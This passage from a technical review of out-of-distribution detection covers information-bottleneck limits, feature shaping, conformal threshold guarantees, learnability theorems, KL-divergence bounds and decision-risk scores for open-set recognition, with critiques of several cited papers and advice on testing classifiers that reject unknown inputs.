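The representation then has no mutual information with $x_2$. If $x_2$ also determines the class labels, the representation has none with the labels either. For example, suppose $x_1$ is the identity of the person in a photograph and $x_2$ is their expression. A network trained to tell people apart would discard the expression and could not detect an unknown expression. Choosing which expressions to include in the training data doesn't help, because that choice depends only on $x_2$ and provides no information about $x_1$.

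The last step seems to assume that the encoder will ignore new expressions as it ignores the old ones. Failure isn't guaranteed without this assumption, because the loss only constrains the representation of training inputs. An encoder could ignore the differences between happy, sad and angry faces and still respond differently to surprise, which it never saw, without increasing its training loss. Networks may well usually generalise by ignoring new expressions too, but minimising the loss doesn't imply it.

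Exact independence is also rare, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover representations that retain a little information about the labels. With seven equally common labels, any method of naming the label from the representation is wrong at least 86% of the time if the representation retains no information about the labels, and at least about 68% of the time if it retains 0.1 nats. The bound doesn't directly give an error rate for deciding whether an input is known.

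The assumption about minimal representations is the hardest to check. Yang and colleagues take it from work that describes deep networks as information bottlenecks. The theorem does not apply to a network whose representation keeps more information than its task needs.

The first theorem also applies to labelled tasks. If the task is to name the known classes, the same proof implies that a minimal representation discards everything independent of those names. An unknown class that differs from the known ones only in the discarded information is then as hard to detect as the new expression. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a dog labelled as a truck.

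Yang and colleagues tested detectors by removing a random quarter of a dataset's classes from training and treating them as unknown. They call this adjacent detection because known and unknown inputs can look almost the same. The datasets contained seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. These are AUROCs in percent, averaged over three random splits.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
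|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation prediction, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction distance | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, best variant on cars and food | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

SimCLR learns to match altered copies of the same image, and the diffusion detector measures how well a generative model fills in masked parts. Neither uses labels, and both did little better than chance on faces and cars. The labelled classifier did better but still did poorly, with an FPR95 over 80% on all three datasets.

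CLIPN, a detector built on a pretrained model of images and text, did well on cars and food, probably because many of the pretraining captions name car models and dishes. Its AUROC on faces was below 50. Captions with the word "angry" describe many things besides faces, including a clenched fist. These results suggest that detection depends on whether training, with or without labels, involved the distinctions that define the known classes.

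SimCLR, which learns without labels, did reasonably well on held-out classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look more different from each other, and very well when the unknown inputs came from a different kind of dataset. Yang and colleagues recommend unlabelled methods where near-identical unknown classes are unlikely or harmless.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't show that the representations lack the information. The rejection score, which measures distance from all the training data, could also miss information that is present. A developer can test this by training a linear classifier on the fixed representation, using labels for both the known and the held-out classes. If the classifier can distinguish the expressions, the representation has kept the information and the rejection score is missing it.

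### Shaping features to separate known from unknown

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the bottleneck to rejection itself. Their paper extends a conference version from 2025. In their objective $Y$ is not the class but a marker, 0 for known inputs and 1 for unknown ones. They start from a trained network's features $Z$ and look for a random transformation of them, $\tilde Z$, that minimises

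$$-D_{\text{sym}} + \alpha\bigl[I(Z;\tilde Z) - \beta\,I(\tilde Z;Y)\bigr].$$

Here $D_{\text{sym}}$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the distributions of $\tilde Z$ for known and unknown inputs. The bracketed term compresses the features while keeping information about whether the input is known.

To make the problem solvable, they treat each feature separately and assume its values on known inputs are normally distributed. They then try three assumptions about unknown inputs and compute the best transformation for each. The results resemble methods that other researchers had found by experiment. A large $\alpha$ flattens the transformation at high values, much like ReAct, an earlier method that clips large features. If unknown inputs have a heavier-tailed distribution, the best transformation sets small values to zero, as some other methods do.

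Applying the same transformation to known and unknown features can never increase the KL divergence between them. Mondal and colleagues say that maximising this divergence needs a constraint because it could otherwise separate the features "arbitrarily far", but its maximum is the divergence of the original features, which any reversible transformation preserves. Shaping therefore adds no information about whether an input is known. If a developer had the two distributions that the theory assumes, their ratio would be the best score for separating known from unknown inputs, without any shaping. The practical benefit of shaping must come from making the features work better with a fixed score, which in Mondal and colleagues' system is the free energy.

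The practical version is a piecewise linear function with seven parameters, and it doesn't compute any information measure. A search tunes the parameters for the best AUROC on validation data containing known and unknown images. The system applies the function to every feature and thresholds the energy of the resulting logits.

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on eight sets of unknown images, the average FPR95 fell from 60.97 with plain energy to 35.82, compared with 42.29 for ReAct. The unknown validation images were only random noise, so the improvement did not depend on examples of the test classes. ASH-S, which both prunes and rescales features, did slightly better, at 34.70.

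The table gives average AUROCs on OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests.

| Known classes | Energy | Shaped features | Best method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.00 | 91.40 | 92.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.15 | 80.60 | 82.00 |
| 200 classes of ImageNet | 88.07 | 89.60 | 90.06 |
| All of ImageNet | 84.03 | 89.00 | 89.00 |

Shaping was the only method to rank among the top three in all four rows, but its gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller than the variation between runs. Following the benchmark's rules, Mondal and colleagues tuned the ImageNet version on images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five unknown test sets. On the sets most similar to ImageNet, shaping raised the AUROC only from 75.89 to 78.15.

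They also count detecting corrupted or stylised images of known classes as a success. This causes false rejections if a developer wants the classifier to still accept a drawing of a dog as a dog.

### A penalty on information about unknown labels

Wang's review combines the ideas in this section into one objective with three terms. Training should minimise

$$I(Z;X) - \beta\,I(Z;Y_{\text{known}}) + \gamma\,I(Z;Y_{\text{unknown}}).$$

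The first two terms are the information bottleneck. The third is meant to suppress misleading information from unknown inputs. The formula allows two readings of $Y_{\text{unknown}}$, and whether the third term would do this depends on which reading is used.

The penalty could apply to information about the identity of the unknown class, such as which letter an image shows. It would then train the network to give all letters similar representations, but that doesn't ensure that the classifier rejects them. If the network represents every letter exactly like a clear 1, the representation contains no information about which letter the image shows. The penalty is then zero, yet the classifier accepts every letter as a 1.

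Alternatively, $Y_{\text{unknown}}$ could mark whether the input is unknown, in which case the penalty would be harmful. If $Z$ had no information about the marker, known and unknown inputs would have identically distributed representations, and every score computed from $Z$ would have an AUROC of 0.5. If known and unknown inputs were equally common, separating them perfectly would incur the largest possible penalty, 0.693 nats. Mondal and colleagues maximise this quantity.

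The third term is also hard to estimate, and Wang gives no estimator for it. If the training data contains only known classes, the unknown label never varies, so the term is zero whatever the network does. A developer therefore needs auxiliary outliers. If these are labelled, the developer could train a classifier to predict their classes from $Z$ and use its performance as an estimate. This gives a lower bound, which is unsuitable as a penalty because it can be low just because the classifier is poor. The average rate of the outliers gives an upper bound and doesn't require outlier labels. But both estimates describe only the outliers in the training set, a limitation shared with Outlier Exposure.

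The origin of the objective is also unclear. Wang credits three sources with the open-world formulation and cites one of them, Zhou and colleagues (2024), beside this formula. The title of Dziugaite and Roy's paper, *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, suggests a different subject. For a related formula on remembering earlier tasks, Wang cites two different papers, one with a title about estimating phase synchronization. Anyone who wants to rely on the three-term objective should first find a paper that derives it.

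Wang also gives a simpler objective that lowers predictive entropy on known inputs and raises it on unknown ones, citing *An Information Theoretical View for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024). As Wang writes it, the first part rewards confident predictions whether or not the label is right, so it needs to be combined with an ordinary classification loss. The second part maximises entropy directly, so its gradients are very small on the outliers that the network most confidently assigns to a known class.

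Wang claims that keeping information about known labels while discarding information about unknown ones "underpins" three existing methods, but this doesn't fit two of them, OpenMax and M2IOSR. OpenMax, as Sun and colleagues describe it, redistributes the softmax probabilities to obtain a probability for an unknown class. Mondal and colleagues list it among methods applied to a classifier after ordinary training. It doesn't alter the representation, so it can't change how much information it contains. M2IOSR does train the representation, but its loss has no term for unknown labels, and it maximises $I(X;Z)$, which Wang's objective minimises.

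## Setting the threshold, and what it can guarantee

Every score needs a threshold for rejecting inputs, and developers usually set it using only known inputs. They keep some labelled digits out of training, score these digits and pick the threshold that accepts 95% of them. If higher scores mean more acceptable inputs, the threshold for 1,000 held-out digits is the 51st lowest score.

Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold, because a network usually gives them better scores than it gives new images of the same classes. The resulting threshold would be too strict and would reject more than 5% of new digits.

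### A guarantee on false rejections

A small change turns this procedure into a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that give guarantees for finite samples. Let $n$ be the number of held-out known inputs and $\delta$ the highest acceptable false rejection rate. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest held-out score, with

$$k = \lfloor \delta\,(n+1) \rfloor,$$

and the system rejects a new input that scores below it.

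Suppose the new input is also from a known class and no two scores are equal. The system rejects it exactly when its score is among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$ scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. The probability of a false rejection is therefore $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\delta$, and ties can only lower this probability.

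The correction matters most when there are few held-out inputs. With 20 held-out digits and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 1 and the false rejection rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. The usual procedure puts the threshold at the second-lowest score, which raises the rate to 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 digits, the two rates are 5.0% and 5.1%. With fewer than 19 digits, $k$ is zero, and the system has to accept everything to keep the guarantee.

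This rate is an average over possible held-out sets, so the threshold from one particular set can give a higher or lower rate. The standard deviation of the actual false rejection rate is about 2.1 percentage points with 100 held-out digits and about 0.2 points with 10,000.

The guaranteed rejection rate for known inputs is also an average over classes. A system that rejects 1% of the inputs from each of nine digits and 41% from the tenth has an overall rate of 5% if all ten are equally common. A developer can avoid this by giving each class its own score, such as its logit, and its own threshold, set on held-out inputs of that class. The system then rejects an input only if it falls below the threshold for every class. A known input can be rejected only if it falls below the threshold for its true class, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. This requires at least 19 held-out inputs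 per class at $\delta = 0.05$, and it gives unknown inputs more chances to pass, since passing for one class is enough.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the held-out inputs and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new camera breaks this assumption, and so can a change in how common each digit is. Choosing the score or its temperature on the held-out digits also breaks it, because the new input had no part in that choice. Developers should do any tuning on a separate set of known inputs.

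### No limit on false acceptances

This proof doesn't involve unknown inputs, so it doesn't limit how many of them the system accepts. A system that ignores the image and rejects one input in twenty at random also has a false rejection rate of 5%, and it accepts 95% of unknown inputs. A good score does much better on many unknown classes, but the calibration doesn't ensure it. With any score, including entropy, energy and mutual information, if the system accepts any images at all, an unknown class that produces only those images has a false acceptance rate of 100%.

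A developer who has examples of unknown classes can run the same procedure on them to limit false acceptances instead. This limit is guaranteed only for unknown inputs from the same source as the examples, so if the threshold was calibrated on Latin letters, the limit may not hold for Devanagari.

Even a known false acceptance rate doesn't determine how many accepted inputs are unknown, because that also depends on how often unknown inputs arrive. Let $\pi$ be their share of all inputs, $\phi$ the share of known inputs that the system accepts and $\rho$ the share of unknown ones. Among accepted inputs, the share that are unknown is

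$$\frac{\pi\rho}{\pi\rho + (1-\pi)\phi}.$$

The table uses $\phi = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.33$, which was the average for the energy score on CIFAR-10 without auxiliary outliers.

| Unknown share of all inputs | Unknown share of accepted inputs | Known share of rejected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 88% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 40% |
| 50% | 26% | 6.9% |

The same classifier and threshold could look excellent or poor depending on how common unknown inputs are in deployment. When unknown inputs are rare, almost all accepted inputs belong to known classes, but a person reviewing the rejected inputs will also see mostly ordinary digits.

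A developer who knows $\pi$ can start from the required precision, the share of accepted inputs that are known. Franc and colleagues showed that the optimal rule keeps the same form under this requirement. To reach 99% precision while accepting 95% of known inputs, a system can accept at most 8.6% of unknown inputs if one input in ten is unknown, and at most 0.96% if half are. The developer cannot estimate $\pi$ or $\rho$ from known inputs alone.

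### When known inputs are enough to learn rejection

A better algorithm can solve this only if it can learn from known inputs to reject every unknown class. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) works out when that is possible. In its setup, an algorithm receives $n$ labelled known examples and chooses a classifier from a given set. It may face any of a collection of situations, each with one distribution of known inputs and one of unknown inputs. Rejection is learnable if some algorithm's expected loss approaches that of the best classifier in the set as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

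The algorithm also has to work for every $\pi$, since its training data contain no information about how common unknown inputs will be. Its choice of classifier can't depend on $\pi$, so its expected loss is a straight line in $\pi$. The lowest achievable loss must then be a straight line too:

$$\min_h R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\min_h R_{\text{known}}(h) + \pi\min_h R_{\text{unknown}}(h).$$

Here $R_{\text{known}}$ and $R_{\text{unknown}}$ are a classifier's expected losses on the two groups and $R_\pi$ is their weighted average. (Where no minimum exists, the limit takes its place.)

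Overlap between known and unknown inputs breaks this condition. Suppose every image the system receives shows the same plain oval, which may be the digit 0 or the letter O, and every mistake has a loss of 1. Always accepting has an expected loss of $\pi$ and always rejecting has $1-\pi$, so the lowest achievable loss is the smaller of the two, which rises to 0.5 when half of the inputs are letters. The right side of the condition is zero for every $\pi$, because accepting makes no mistakes on digits and rejecting makes none on letters. No choice made without knowing $\pi$ is best in both cases.

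Fang and colleagues proved that rejection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible situation, unless the available classifiers all reject the same inputs. Their second impossibility theorem shows that rejection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown classes do not overlap. It applies when the classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learnability, and neural networks usually have one. The theorem also requires that at least one classifier rejects each point and that there is no limit on how many points the classifiers can accept. Rejection is hard to learn because a finite sample of digits leaves gaps, which could contain either digits that the sample missed or an unknown class.

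Several further assumptions make rejection learnable:

- There are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap, and a large enough network.
- There are finitely many possible distributions of known inputs, and for each of them one classifier is close to the best on known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany it.
- Known and unknown inputs together cover a fixed region with a density that stays within fixed limits, and some available classifier makes no mistakes. (The classifiers also need a finite Natarajan dimension, a version of VC dimension for several classes.)
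- Known and unknown inputs are always at least some fixed distance apart, within a bounded space.

The first assumption holds for digital images, but this helps little in practice. A 28 by 28 image with 256 grey levels has about $10^{1888}$ possible values. A learner that accepts only exact copies of its training images would satisfy the theorem, since it never accepts an unknown input and would eventually have seen nearly every digit image that occurs.

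Fang and colleagues present this result as theoretical support for thresholds on confidence and energy, because it covers networks that use those scores. That support seems weak, because learnability means that some algorithm can find a good network, and ordinary training may not be that algorithm. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one score over the other.

The fourth assumption is more relevant to someone building a classifier. Fang and colleagues connect it with "far" unknowns, such as textures for a digit classifier. They add that "near" unknowns, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, may overlap with the known inputs and so may not be learnable. They leave the theory of that case open.

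### Later learnability results

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, but the algorithm still has to choose one ranking of inputs before any unknown class appears, and the best ranking for one unknown class may not be the best for another. If there are finitely many inputs and the known and unknown classes don't overlap, AUROC is learnable exactly when, in each situation, some available score ranks every known input above every unknown one.

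The 2022 definition requires a number of examples that is sufficient for every situation in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed it by letting that number depend on the distribution of known inputs, so that a more complicated distribution can need more examples. Ruling out overlap was still not enough, even with no restriction on the classifiers. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The table shows the results under further assumptions.

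| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable if the number of examples can vary | Learnable with one number for all situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Minimum distance between known and unknown | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| Known density, or unknown density, changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| Known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
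| Known region is convex and known inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Their general procedure accepts a point only if no situation consistent with the training data would make it unknown. With a minimum distance $\tau$, it accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example. With a convex region, it accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. A gradual density helps because an unknown class can't put much of its probability into a small gap if its density can't rise steeply.

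The distance rule shows how many examples such a guarantee might need. To cover the known region, the training set needs an example in nearly every cell of a grid whose cells are no more than $\tau$ across. With ten cells along each axis, the grid has 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. Real data may occupy only a small share of them, but that is not one of the theorem's assumptions.

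Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. If a score is computed from a network's features, the minimum distance has to separate the features themselves. The network whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats doesn't meet this condition, however different the photographs are.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that learning a class from positive examples alone is closely connected to out-of-distribution detection. It credits Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis with methods that learn every class of finite VC dimension this way when the distribution meets a mild smoothness condition. This guarantee, like the one for gradual densities above, depends on an assumption about the distribution.

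### Bounds based on KL divergence

Wang proposes guarantees of a different kind, in which KL divergence limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data. The first is

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \alpha\,D(P_{\text{test}}\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that represents the model's sensitivity to changes in the data. Wang credits it to Duchi and Namkoong (2019).

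The inequality fails for small changes. Suppose a classifier is always wrong on one type of image and always right on another, and the two types are equally common in training. The error rate is 0.5. If the first type makes up 60% of the test images, the error rate rises by 0.1, but the KL divergence is only 0.020. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound on the error rate is 0.52, but the true rate is 0.6.

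A larger $\alpha$ only moves the problem to smaller changes.

| Test error rate | Increase from 0.5 | KL divergence | Smallest $\alpha$ that works | $\sqrt{D/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0201 | 5.0 | 0.1003 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00020 | 50 | 0.0100 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.0000020 | 500 | 0.0010 |

When the change in error rate is ten times smaller, the divergence is a hundred times smaller, so no fixed $\alpha$ is enough.

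The last column comes from a bound that does hold for any loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, with expected losses $R_P$ and $R_Q$, and write $D$ for $D(Q\,\|\,P)$. For any positive $\lambda$, multiply $P$ by $e^{\lambda\ell}$ and divide by $Z = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ to get a new distribution. The KL divergence of $Q$ from this new distribution can't be negative, and expanding it gives

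$$D - \lambda R_Q + \ln Z \ge 0.$$

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded variables, gives $\ln Z \le \lambda R_P + \lambda^2/8$. Substituting this and dividing by $\lambda$ leads to

$$R_Q \le R_P + \frac{D}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/\lambda$, this is Wang's formula plus a missing term, $1/(8\alpha)$. The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8D}$, where it becomes

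$$R_Q \le R_P + \sqrt{D/2}.$$

This bound is almost exact in the example, but it is rarely useful for images. It gives no information once $D$ reaches 2, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The divergences of independent features add up, so 1,000 features that each contribute only 0.002 nats bring $D$ to 2.

For unknown classes, the problem is worse. If any of the test inputs fall where known inputs never occur, the divergence is infinite and neither bound gives any information. Wang defines the distributions over inputs and labels together, which makes the divergence infinite for every unknown class, since the label "unknown" never occurs in training. A simple identity is more informative:

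$$R_{\text{test}} = (1-\pi)R_{\text{known}} + \pi R_{\text{unknown}}.$$

If one input in ten is unknown and the loss on known inputs is 0.05, the total loss is at most 0.145. Lowering that limit requires information about $R_{\text{unknown}}$, which is the false acceptance rate if each false acceptance has a loss of 1.

Wang's bound for open-world learning adds a term for how well the classifier generalises on known classes:

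$$R_{\text{open}} \le \hat R_{\text{known}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(Z;X_{\text{known}})}{n}} + \gamma\,D(P_{\text{unknown}}\,\|\,P_{\text{known}}).$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{known}}$ is the error on the training data. The last term has the same faults as before, and the middle term fails even without unknown inputs. Wang adapts the middle term from a valid type of bound that uses the mutual information between a model's parameters and its whole training set. The new formula instead uses the mutual information between a representation and one input, which doesn't measure memorisation.

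Suppose there are a billion equally common inputs, each with a label fixed by a coin toss. A model that memorises the labels of 50,000 inputs makes no training errors but is wrong about half the time on new inputs. If its representation identifies each input, $I(Z;X)$ is 20.7 nats, and the middle term limits the error to 2.9%.

### The proposed safety condition

Wang also suggests treating a model as safe to deploy when

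$$D(P_{\text{unknown}}\,\|\,P_{\text{known}}) < \epsilon.$$

Rejecting unknown classes requires the opposite condition. A small divergence means that unknown inputs have nearly the same distribution as known ones, so no score can separate them well. If the loss is 1 when the system rejects an input and 0 when it accepts one, the square-root bound implies that the rejection rates for unknown and known inputs differ by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the difference is at most 0.1, so a system that accepts 95% of known inputs must accept at least 85% of unknown ones. Its AUROC can't exceed 0.595, whichever score it uses.

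Unknown inputs that never look like known ones are the easiest to reject, but their divergence is infinite, so they fail the condition. The condition makes more sense for new versions of known classes, such as digits in slightly different handwriting, where the correct response is still to name the digit.

Requiring a large divergence wouldn't work either. Suppose 99% of unknown inputs have the same distribution as known inputs and the other 1% lie where known inputs never occur. The divergence is infinite, but a system that accepts 95% of known inputs still accepts at least 94% of unknown inputs.

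### Estimating the risk of each decision

Developers who can't get a guarantee for the whole system can still estimate which of its decisions are most likely to be wrong and send those to a person. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) does this for systems with a gallery of enrolled identities, such as faces or voices. The system compares a new image, called a probe, with a stored prototype for each identity, and accepts the probe as the most similar identity if the similarity reaches a threshold. The paper's method, MPRisk, leaves the network, gallery and threshold unchanged.

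The method uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability $P_i$ for each enrolled identity $i$ and a probability $P_0$ for "unknown". Its statistical model assumes that each enrolled identity's images lie around its prototype, that unknown identities are spread evenly over the feature space, and that half of all probes are unknown.

An earlier method from the same group, HolUE, measures the KL divergence of these probabilities from their values before the system processed the probe. A large divergence means that the probe provided a lot of information, but the decision can still be risky. For example, if ten outcomes are equally likely at first and two of them end up with probability 0.5 each, the divergence is 1.61 nats and the best choice is wrong half the time. If one instead ends up with 0.7 and the other nine share the rest equally, the divergence is lower, at 1.03 nats, even though the best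 choice is wrong only 30% of the time. The divergence also depends on all the outcomes, including uncertainty between enrolled identities that doesn't matter once the system has rejected the probe. HolUE therefore needs a second, nonlinear model, trained on examples of the system's mistakes, to turn the divergence into a useful score.

MPRisk instead uses the probabilities of the mistakes that are possible after each decision:

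- for an accepted probe, the probability $P_0$ that it is unknown, and the total probability of the other enrolled identities;
- for a rejected probe, the probability $1-P_0$ that it belongs to someone enrolled.

A fourth term accounts for poor images. A blurred photograph of an enrolled person may land far from every prototype, which gives it a $P_0$ close to 1 and makes the rejection look safe. This term multiplies $P_0$ by a measure of the spread in the network's estimate of the image's features, so it is high for rejected probes of low quality. The final score is a weighted sum, with weights chosen on validation data that includes mistakes.

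Erlygin and colleagues measured how quickly the system's F1 score improves as the most doubtful decisions are removed. On their scale, 1 is the best possible removal order, 0 is a random order and negative values are worse than random. "Linear KL" combines the two parts of HolUE's divergence using tuned weights but no nonlinear model. The percentages are the false acceptance rates of the recognition systems.

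| Data | Confidence | Linear KL | HolUE | MPRisk, equal weights | MPRisk, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (IJB-C), 5% | 0.74 | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Faces (IJB-C), 20% | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Whales and dolphins, 10% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Voices (VoxBlink), 5% | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia), 10% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
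| Questions (Yahoo Answers), 10% | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.15 | 0.66 |

Tuned MPRisk was clearly better than HolUE on five of nine datasets and clearly worse on Yahoo Answers. The face results support the argument against KL divergence, but the Yahoo results don't. For finding mistakes on Yahoo with the unadjusted divergence, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.18. The paper seems to treat high divergence as a sign of uncertainty, when it should be a sign of certainty. Reversing the score would give 0.82, which fits the good result for linear KL in the table.

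The equal-weight results show that the model's probabilities are inaccurate on Yahoo Answers. If they were correct, adding the first three terms with equal weights would give the exact chance of a mistake, and no other score computed from the same information could have a higher AUROC for finding mistakes. However, the equal-weight score had an AUROC of 0.59 and the tuned one 0.79. The equal-weight score also includes the fourth term, but that term made almost no difference to the equal-weight results, so it can't explain the gap. The model's assumptions that half of all probes are unknown and that unknown identities are evenly spread are likely reasons for the inaccuracy.

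Calibrating the final score on validation data didn't always fix this. The average gap between predicted and actual error rates was 2 percentage points on IJB-C but 42 on DBPedia. A developer can use the score to choose which decisions a person should check first, but shouldn't read it as a probability of error without testing it against actual error rates.

Tuning the weights can also make the most serious mistakes harder to find. Nearly all the errors on Yahoo Answers were false rejections, so tuning favoured finding those, and the AUROC for finding false acceptances fell to 0.20. If a building's access system used weights tuned this way, the few strangers it let in would be among the last decisions anyone checked. Erlygin and colleagues recommend choosing the weights according to the harm each kind of mistake would do in actual use. They didn't test how well the weights work when that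 harm or the gallery changes.

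## Testing a classifier that rejects

Calibration on known inputs doesn't limit how often a classifier accepts unknown ones, so a developer has to measure these false acceptances on unknown inputs. The result depends heavily on which unknown inputs the developer chooses.

### Designing the test

A developer with labelled photographs of 200 bird species could reasonably train the classifier to recognise 100 of them, use another 50 as auxiliary outliers and for choosing settings such as the temperature, and save the last 50 for the final test. This avoids the weakness in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, who chose their settings on other images of the same unknown classes used in the test.

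The held-out birds are near unknowns. The test should also include far unknowns, such as mammals or textures, because a score that works well on one group can fail on the other. An average over both depends mostly on how many images of each the tester included, so the two results should be reported separately.

Unknown images from a different dataset may also differ from the known ones in resolution or cropping, so a method can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the new classes. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) measures this effect by checking how much of a reported gain remains when the unknown dataset changes. It notes that the OpenOOD benchmark supplies separate unknown images for validation and that researchers use them to choose all their hyperparameters. A tester can choose settings on one unknown dataset and test on another, and can include held-out classes from the known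 dataset, whose photographs come from the same source as the known images.

The labels of unknown images need checking too. An earlier project that relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images marked 474 of them as showing no ImageNet class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) inspected these 474 more closely. They confirmed 205 as unknown, found an ImageNet class in 197 and could not settle the other 72. Labelling known images as unknown makes a good score look worse than it is. If a tenth of the "unknown" images actually show known classes, a perfect score that accepts 95% of known inputs will have an FPR95 of about 9.5%.

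Results also vary with the random seed and the choice of held-out classes. Suppose a method's AUROC has a standard deviation of 2 points between class splits and 0.5 points between seeds. Training with five seeds on one split gives an average with a standard deviation of about 2.0, because all five runs share the same split. Training with one seed on each of five splits lowers it to 0.9. A developer who has time for only a few runs should therefore change the split each time.

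A useful report would include:

- accuracy on the known classes with no rejection;
- the correct classification rate and the false acceptance rate at the threshold the developer plans to use, which must come from known inputs outside the test set;
- the AUROC and FPR95 for near and far unknowns;
- the unknown classes with the highest false acceptance rates, since an average can hide a species that the system nearly always accepts.

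Comparisons between methods should use thresholds that reject the same share of known inputs. Otherwise, a method can look safer simply because it rejects more inputs of every kind.

### When AUROC hides a poor operating point

Suppose one score ranks 90% of the known birds above every unknown bird and the other 10% below every unknown bird. Its AUROC is 0.90. Accepting 95% of the known birds requires a threshold below every unknown bird's score, so FPR95 is 100%.

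A second score also has an AUROC of 0.90, but its values for known and unknown birds follow two overlapping normal distributions with equal spread. Its FPR95 is 43%. But if the developer is willing to reject 10% of the known birds, the classifier accepts no unknown birds with the first score and 30% of them with the second. The developer can't use AUROC to choose between the scores because it is the same for both.

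Real scores show a milder version of this. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained linear classifiers on the features of DINOv2, a large image network pretrained without labels. They tested the classifiers on three datasets whose unknown classes resemble the known ones: CUB (100 known and 100 unknown bird species), Aircraft (50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants) and their version of ImageNet-hard (500 known and 980 unknown classes). Each cell gives the AUROC, then FPR95.

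| Score | CUB | Aircraft | ImageNet-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.852, 82.4% | 0.648, 80.4% | 0.846, 58.9% |
| Largest logit | 0.836, 78.0% | 0.565, 95.1% | 0.899, 53.9% |
| Energy | 0.831, 78.2% | 0.555, 95.2% | 0.901, 53.7% |
| GEN | 0.834, 79.2% | 0.575, 91.9% | 0.895, 54.6% |
| CADRef | 0.822, 66.1% | 0.527, 82.2% | 0.906, 49.8% |
| ViM | 0.826, 61.5% | 0.653, 76.9% | 0.918, 46.6% |

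GEN is the generalised entropy described earlier. CADRef and ViM also use the network's features. On CUB, confidence has the best AUROC in the table but the worst FPR95. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the known birds, it also accepts more than four fifths of the unknown ones.

### Comparing entropy, confidence, logit and energy scores

The rankings in the same table change with the dataset, even though the pretrained network is the same. Confidence has a much higher AUROC than energy on Aircraft, 0.648 against 0.555, but a lower one on ImageNet-hard. The largest logit, energy and GEN have AUROCs within 0.02 of one another on every dataset, so choosing among these three would matter less than choosing between them and confidence.

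The earlier results from *Generative Cross-Entropy* showed that the gap between Shannon entropy and confidence can be even smaller. These are the AUROCs for its ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Unknown images | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.24 ± 0.47 | 86.06 ± 0.46 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.40 ± 3.43 | 88.16 ± 3.19 |

The gaps are 0.18 and 0.24 points. The second gap could be real despite the large spread on house numbers, because both scores come from the same five networks and could rise and fall together. Subtracting one AUROC from the other for each network would test this, but the paper doesn't report those differences. Even if the gap is real, it is too small to affect many decisions.

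Comparisons between separately trained networks don't have this advantage. With the generalized cross-entropy loss, which is meant to tolerate wrong labels, entropy had an AUROC of 90.41 ± 2.09 on house numbers. That is 2.0 points higher than with ordinary training, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so five seeds are too few to tell which loss is better for rejection.

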